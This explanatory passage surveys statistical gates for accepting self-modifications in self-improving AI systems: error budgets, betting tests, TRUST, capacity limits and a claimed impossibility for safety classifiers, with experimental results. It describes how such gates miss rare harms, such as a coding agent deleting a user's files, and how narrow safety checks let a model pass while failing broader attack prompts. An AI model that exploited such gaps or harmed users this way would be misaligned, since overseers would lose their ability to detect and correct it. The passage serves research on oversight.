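Even when a test limits the chance of error in each decision, the chance of making at least one error grows over many decisions. Wu and colleagues therefore give the whole run an error budget, such as 5%, and divide it among the decisions. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of ever accepting a non-improvement is at most 5%, however long the run lasts. This holds even when each candidate depends on earlier results, as long as the evidence for each decision is fresh.

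An endless run needs allowances that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, one suitable allowance for decision *n* is

αₙ = 0.05 × 6 ÷ (π² × n²)

To turn this into a number of tasks, score each task +1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the current version does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these paired scores is the observed gain, *g*. According to Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate that is no improvement has a chance of at most e^(−N × g² ÷ 2) of showing a gain of *g* or more on *N* tasks. Setting this equal to αₙ gives

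N = 2 × ln(1/αₙ) ÷ g²

The table shows how many tasks are needed to accept an observed gain of 5 points, and how large the gain must be if only 200 tasks are available.

| Decision | Allowed error | Tasks for a 5-point gain | Gain needed on 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 2,800 | 19 points |
| 10th | 0.03% | 6,500 | 28 points |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 10,200 | 36 points |

The hundredth decision has an allowance 10,000 times smaller than the first but needs fewer than four times as many tasks. The main difficulty is the first decision. Testing two versions on 2,800 tasks each would cost about $33,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimated price per task, more than that system's whole run cost. SWE-bench Verified has far fewer than 2,800 tasks.

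Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it allows for the two versions disagreeing on every task. If they disagree on only 15% of tasks, and the candidate wins two thirds of those, it again leads by 5 points. An exact test that counts only the disagreements would need about 250 tasks for the first decision and 1,250 for the hundredth. That is far fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires, but a candidate that is really 5 points better would still fail the test about half the time, because its observed gain would often be below 5 points.

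### Testing by betting

Wu and colleagues also use a test that can stop early, which works like a series of bets that the candidate is better. The system starts with 1 unit of imaginary capital and stakes, say, a fifth of it on each comparison, so the capital grows by 20% after a win and shrinks by 20% after a loss. If the candidate is no improvement, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. For the first decision in the table, this threshold is 33, which takes 20 wins in a row or a longer series with some losses.

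A poorly chosen stake can make the test miss real improvements, although the guarantee against false acceptance still holds. If the candidate wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, staking one fifth of the capital each time makes the capital shrink slightly in the long run, so the test may never accept the candidate even though it is better.

### What the Statistical Gödel Machine achieved

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that calculates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides each curve. A rule that accepted changes after a small test let through at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine let through none and had a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the small test, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler rule, which allowed a 5% error in every decision without a shared budget,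 also let through no harmful changes and needed less testing. When the researchers required more accurate areas, the small test let through no harmful changes either, so the extra evidence brought no benefit.

In a second set of simulations, with 40 proposals per run, the shared budget reduced the percentage of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. Almost all the false acceptances it prevented involved changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. It also rejected more of the useful changes, and final performance was worse in all four settings. In the settings with the smallest improvements, it accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 under the simpler rule.

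A third experiment tested a real learning system, an image classifier that chose between ways of continuing its training. It made two decisions, each based on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. The first candidate led the current version by 11.9 points, and the system accepted it. The second had led by 0.4 points during development but was level with the current version in the confirmation test, so the system rejected it. On a separate set of 12,804 images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added only 0.04 points.

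This run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to measure an error rate. The test was also unusually quick, taking about half a minute per decision to classify the 25,000 images. Because the images came from a fixed pool, the guarantee applies to accuracy on that pool. Drawing a new random sample for each test keeps the test valid for the pool, but the classifier could still gradually adapt to the pool.

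Wu and colleagues have also withdrawn several results from the first version of their paper. That version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, but the correctly matched comparisons give 1.5 points. For some other accepted candidates, the published figures do not support the claim that they passed the test. The error budget's guarantee holds only if researchers apply the test correctly.

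### Limiting the share of bad changes

A gate, or acceptance rule, that rejects every change never accepts a bad one, but it also prevents any improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) therefore uses a weaker guarantee that leaves more room for improvement. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of accepting even one.

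Under this rule, each acceptance makes later tests less strict. Gao and colleagues' settings for 30 proposals give a basic allowance of 1% for the first decision. This rises to 5% after four acceptances, because one more mistake would then be only one of five accepted changes. A language model can raise or lower the allowance depending on how promising a candidate looks. The guarantee holds even if the language model is wrong, because its adjustments cannot exceed the remaining budget.

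TRUST also reuses the validation tasks that decide acceptance, and raises the standard of evidence to compensate. The guarantee depends on this correction being large enough, but Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size from the data.

The researchers compared TRUST with four other gates on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, using two language models. Each gate had 200 validation tasks, and the results were measured on 300 held-out tasks. The greedy gate accepts any change that scores higher. PACE, ZayxShawn's proposed test, limits the error in each decision but not over the whole run. The other two gates are versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine. The table averages the results over the six combinations of task set and model.

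| Gate | Final gain | Accepted changes that were not improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% |

The Bernstein gate, whose test accounts for how much the scores vary, accepted nothing. The Hoeffding gate accepted three changes in 30 runs. These results fit the calculation above, in which 200 tasks are enough only for gains of about 19 points or more.

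The greedy gate gained almost as much as TRUST, although nearly half of the changes it accepted were not improvements. Most of the mistakes must have been small, or other changes made up for them. TRUST's main advantage was stability. The largest drop in held-out performance during a run averaged 5.0 points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST.

TRUST's measured results are much better than its guarantee. Gao and colleagues allowed an expected 30% of accepted changes to be unacceptable, and counted a change as unacceptable only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points. A system could accept five changes that each lower its true score by 9 points, fall from 80% to 35%, and still satisfy the guarantee. Wu and colleagues warn that small losses can add up this way, so they require evidence of a real improvement before accepting each change.

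### The two-gate rule

A self-modifying system can also become so flexible that good results no longer show that it has learned anything. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this problem for programs that learn to predict answers from examples.

The flexibility of a family of predictors is called its capacity. One measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a predictor divides points on a line into "yes" and "no" according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree 1 can produce any pattern for two points, and one of degree 99 can do so for 100 points. A program that may use degree 99 can therefore fit 100 examples perfectly even if their answers were assigned by coin toss, so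 its perfect score is no evidence that it will predict the next example correctly.

If a family of predictors has limited capacity, enough examples make it unlikely that any predictor in it looks much better than it is. If the capacity is unlimited, no number of examples is enough for every possible source of data, because some predictor can always fit them by accident. Wang and colleagues prove that guarantees of this general kind survive self-modification exactly when all the predictors the system could reach, taken together, have limited capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a system whose versions each consist of one fixed predictor still has unlimited capacity if it can choose any predictor as its next version.

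The agent in their model resembles a Gödel machine because it changes itself only after proving that the change raises its utility. But the proof covers only immediate utility on the current evidence. If that utility rewards a closer fit to that evidence and greater capacity, the agent can prove that each change is beneficial and still end up unable to learn reliably.

Their remedy is a two-gate rule. A change must pass both:

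- **Validation gate:** The new version's error rate on separate validation data must be lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest sampling error that any permitted predictor is likely to have, and τ is the required real improvement.
- **Capacity gate:** The new version must belong to a family that somebody fixed before looking at the validation data, with a capacity of at most *K*.

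The validation gate includes a 2ε margin because the old version's measured error could be too high by ε and the new one's too low by ε. Even then, each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 40%, the best permitted predictor has an error rate of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the system can accept at most 15 changes.

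The same validation data can serve for many decisions, because ε covers every permitted predictor at once, including those the system finds by studying earlier results. However, covering them all takes many examples. Apart from constant factors, ε is about √(K/n) for capacity K and *n* validation examples, so with a capacity of 1,000, an ε of 2 percentage points would take roughly 2.5 million examples. The bound for STOP required so many tasks for the same reason. For a coding agent with a fixed language model, one way to cap capacity would be to limit the scaffold's length.

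The rule works only if the gates stay fixed or every change to them preserves the capacity limit. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of protecting the gates.

### A claimed impossibility

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that tests face a more basic limit. In his model, a gate examines some measurements of each proposed change and accepts or rejects it. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step *n*, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the chance that it accepts a safe one. He asks for two things:

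- The sum of all δₙ is finite, so the total risk stays bounded.
- The sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so the system never stops accepting useful changes.

His main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap. Any range of measurements that occurs among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones, though perhaps less often. To accept fewer unsafe changes, the gate must accept a smaller range of measurements, and it then loses safe changes too. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, turns this into

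TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

The constants *C* and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is below 1. If the measurements of both groups follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, *C* can be about 2.7 and β can be 2/3. A gate that accepts one in every 1,000 unsafe changes can then accept at most 2.7% of the safe ones.

If δₙ shrinks as 1/n², the limit on TPRₙ shrinks as 1/n^(4/3), and the sum of these limits is finite. With the 5% budget from the earlier table, the sum is below 1, so even if every step of an endless run offered a safe change, the gate would accept fewer than one on average over the whole run.

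Scrivens also calculates the best possible result for a limited run. With the same overlap and a total risk of 1.0 spread over a million steps, each step is allowed a risk of one in a million. The best gate then accepts about 87 of every million safe changes. He compares this with a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones, or about 500,000 of every million.

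Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the claim. The theorem covers risk allowances that shrink at least as fast as 1/n^p for some *p* above 1. If they shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, as 1/(n × (ln n)²) does, a gate may be able to satisfy both conditions. Useful acceptances would still be very rare in a run of realistic length.

### The proposed verifier

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version that has passed a safety check with some room to spare, the margin *m*. For a robot, this could be its smallest distance from any obstacle. The verifier also needs a Lipschitz constant *L*, an upper limit on how much the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in its parameters. It accepts any version whose parameters lie within a distance of

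r = m ÷ L

from the checked version. Within this distance the path shifts by less than *m*, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. Checking the distance takes very little time. When the system reaches the edge of this region, it can run the full safety check again and start a new region from there.

The proof is sound if *m* and *L* are correct, but it doesn't show that verifiers succeed where classifiers must fail. The verifier is itself a rule that accepts or rejects changes by their distance from the checked version. No unsafe change lies within the region, so safe and unsafe changes do not fully overlap when measured by this distance. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the verifier, and it wouldn't apply to a classifier that used the same distance.

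### The companion experiments

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifier set-ups on random changes to a 240-parameter neural network that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. All 18 failed to meet the two conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, which the system retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deeper network classified all its training examples correctly but accepted many unsafe changes in the test.

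These failures are weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem. The classifiers learned from at most 1,000 labelled examples in the baseline tests, and most used a fixed threshold. Any gate with a constant error rate above zero will exceed every risk budget if it runs long enough, whether or not the theorem is true.

The comparison with the verifier is also uneven. In the main run, the verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes, and all were safe. But those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones used to test the classifiers, and a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. Scrivens reports that the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million changes of the larger size.

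Repeating the full check and starting new regions proved more useful. A simulated robot arm improved steadily across ten successive regions with no unsafe acceptances. When Scrivens added obstacles, however, one of five runs had six unsafe acceptances in 400 checks. The theorem rules this out if the constants are right, so the estimated value of *L* was probably too low in that run. He has proven values of *L* for robot controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, but for large language models he relies on estimates.

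### Does this contradict the Statistical Gödel Machine?

The Statistical Gödel Machine can also use an error budget that shrinks as 1/n², and it is meant to accept useful changes. This is compatible with Scrivens's theorem because the theorem assumes a fixed overlap, whereas the Statistical Gödel Machine can reduce the overlap by collecting more samples for each decision.

Averaging *N* independent results reduces chance variation by a factor of √N, so the separation between good and bad changes, measured in standard deviations, grows in proportion to √N. In the million-step example, the centres of the two groups were one standard deviation apart. Increasing the separation to 4.75 standard deviations takes 4.75², or about 23, times as many samples per decision. A gate with the same allowance of one in a million would then accept half of the safe changes, raising the total accepted from 87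 to 500,000, the same as for the verifier.

Later decisions need more evidence, but the amount grows slowly if the improvements stay the same size. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a test for a 5-point gain needs about 3,700 more tasks for each tenfold increase in the number of decisions. The millionth decision would need about 25,000 tasks.

Wu and colleagues prove a result similar to Scrivens's for systems that cannot keep increasing the number of samples per decision. If each decision rests on a limited number of win-or-loss results and the error allowances have a finite sum, the system will almost certainly stop accepting changes at some point. The proof applies even to the slowly shrinking allowances that Scrivens's theorem does not cover, because a limited number of wins and losses can favour a good change over a useless one only up to a fixed factor, while measurements that follow a bell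 curve can occasionally provide much stronger evidence. With 512 results per decision, though, the factor is as large as 2^512, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of when the system will stop accepting changes.

A score can't exceed 100%, so an agent that starts at 50% can gain 5 points at most ten times. To keep improving indefinitely on the same scale, it must make smaller and smaller gains, and detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. The Statistical Gödel Machine can therefore avoid the impossibility only by running more and more tasks for each decision.

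Extra samples also help only if they show a difference between good and bad changes. If an unsafe version behaves exactly like a safe one on every task in the test, the separation is zero no matter how many tasks are run.

### Beyond the guarantees

A gate that tests for a higher average score can accept a change that causes rare but serious harm. For example, a new version of a coding agent might solve 5% more tasks but delete a user's files once in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate of such accidents is below one in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 trials without an accident. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses of this kind.

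The guarantees also assume that the test tasks represent future tasks. If the requirements change later, as they did for the optimised permission checkers, neither an error budget nor a capacity limit corrects for the change. Scrivens's verifier covers only the situations in which somebody checked the original version, so new obstacles require a new check.

A confirmation test also leaves out the effects of later rewrites, which the Gödel machine's target theorem takes into account. Wu and colleagues accept that their method does not restore this part of the original guarantee.

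No statistical method can correct a test that fails to measure what matters. In another experiment, Scrivens applied his verifier while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. A periodic safety check tested the model on ten prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the model passed all 42 checks. He then repeated the training with a safety check of 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, and the model failed 20 of 49 checks. The verifier accepted about the same share of training steps in both runs, 79% and 75.5%, because it measures only how far the parameters have moved since the last check. Testing the first model on the same ten prompts a thousand times would have given a very precise estimate of how it answered those prompts, but would not have shown how it answered others.
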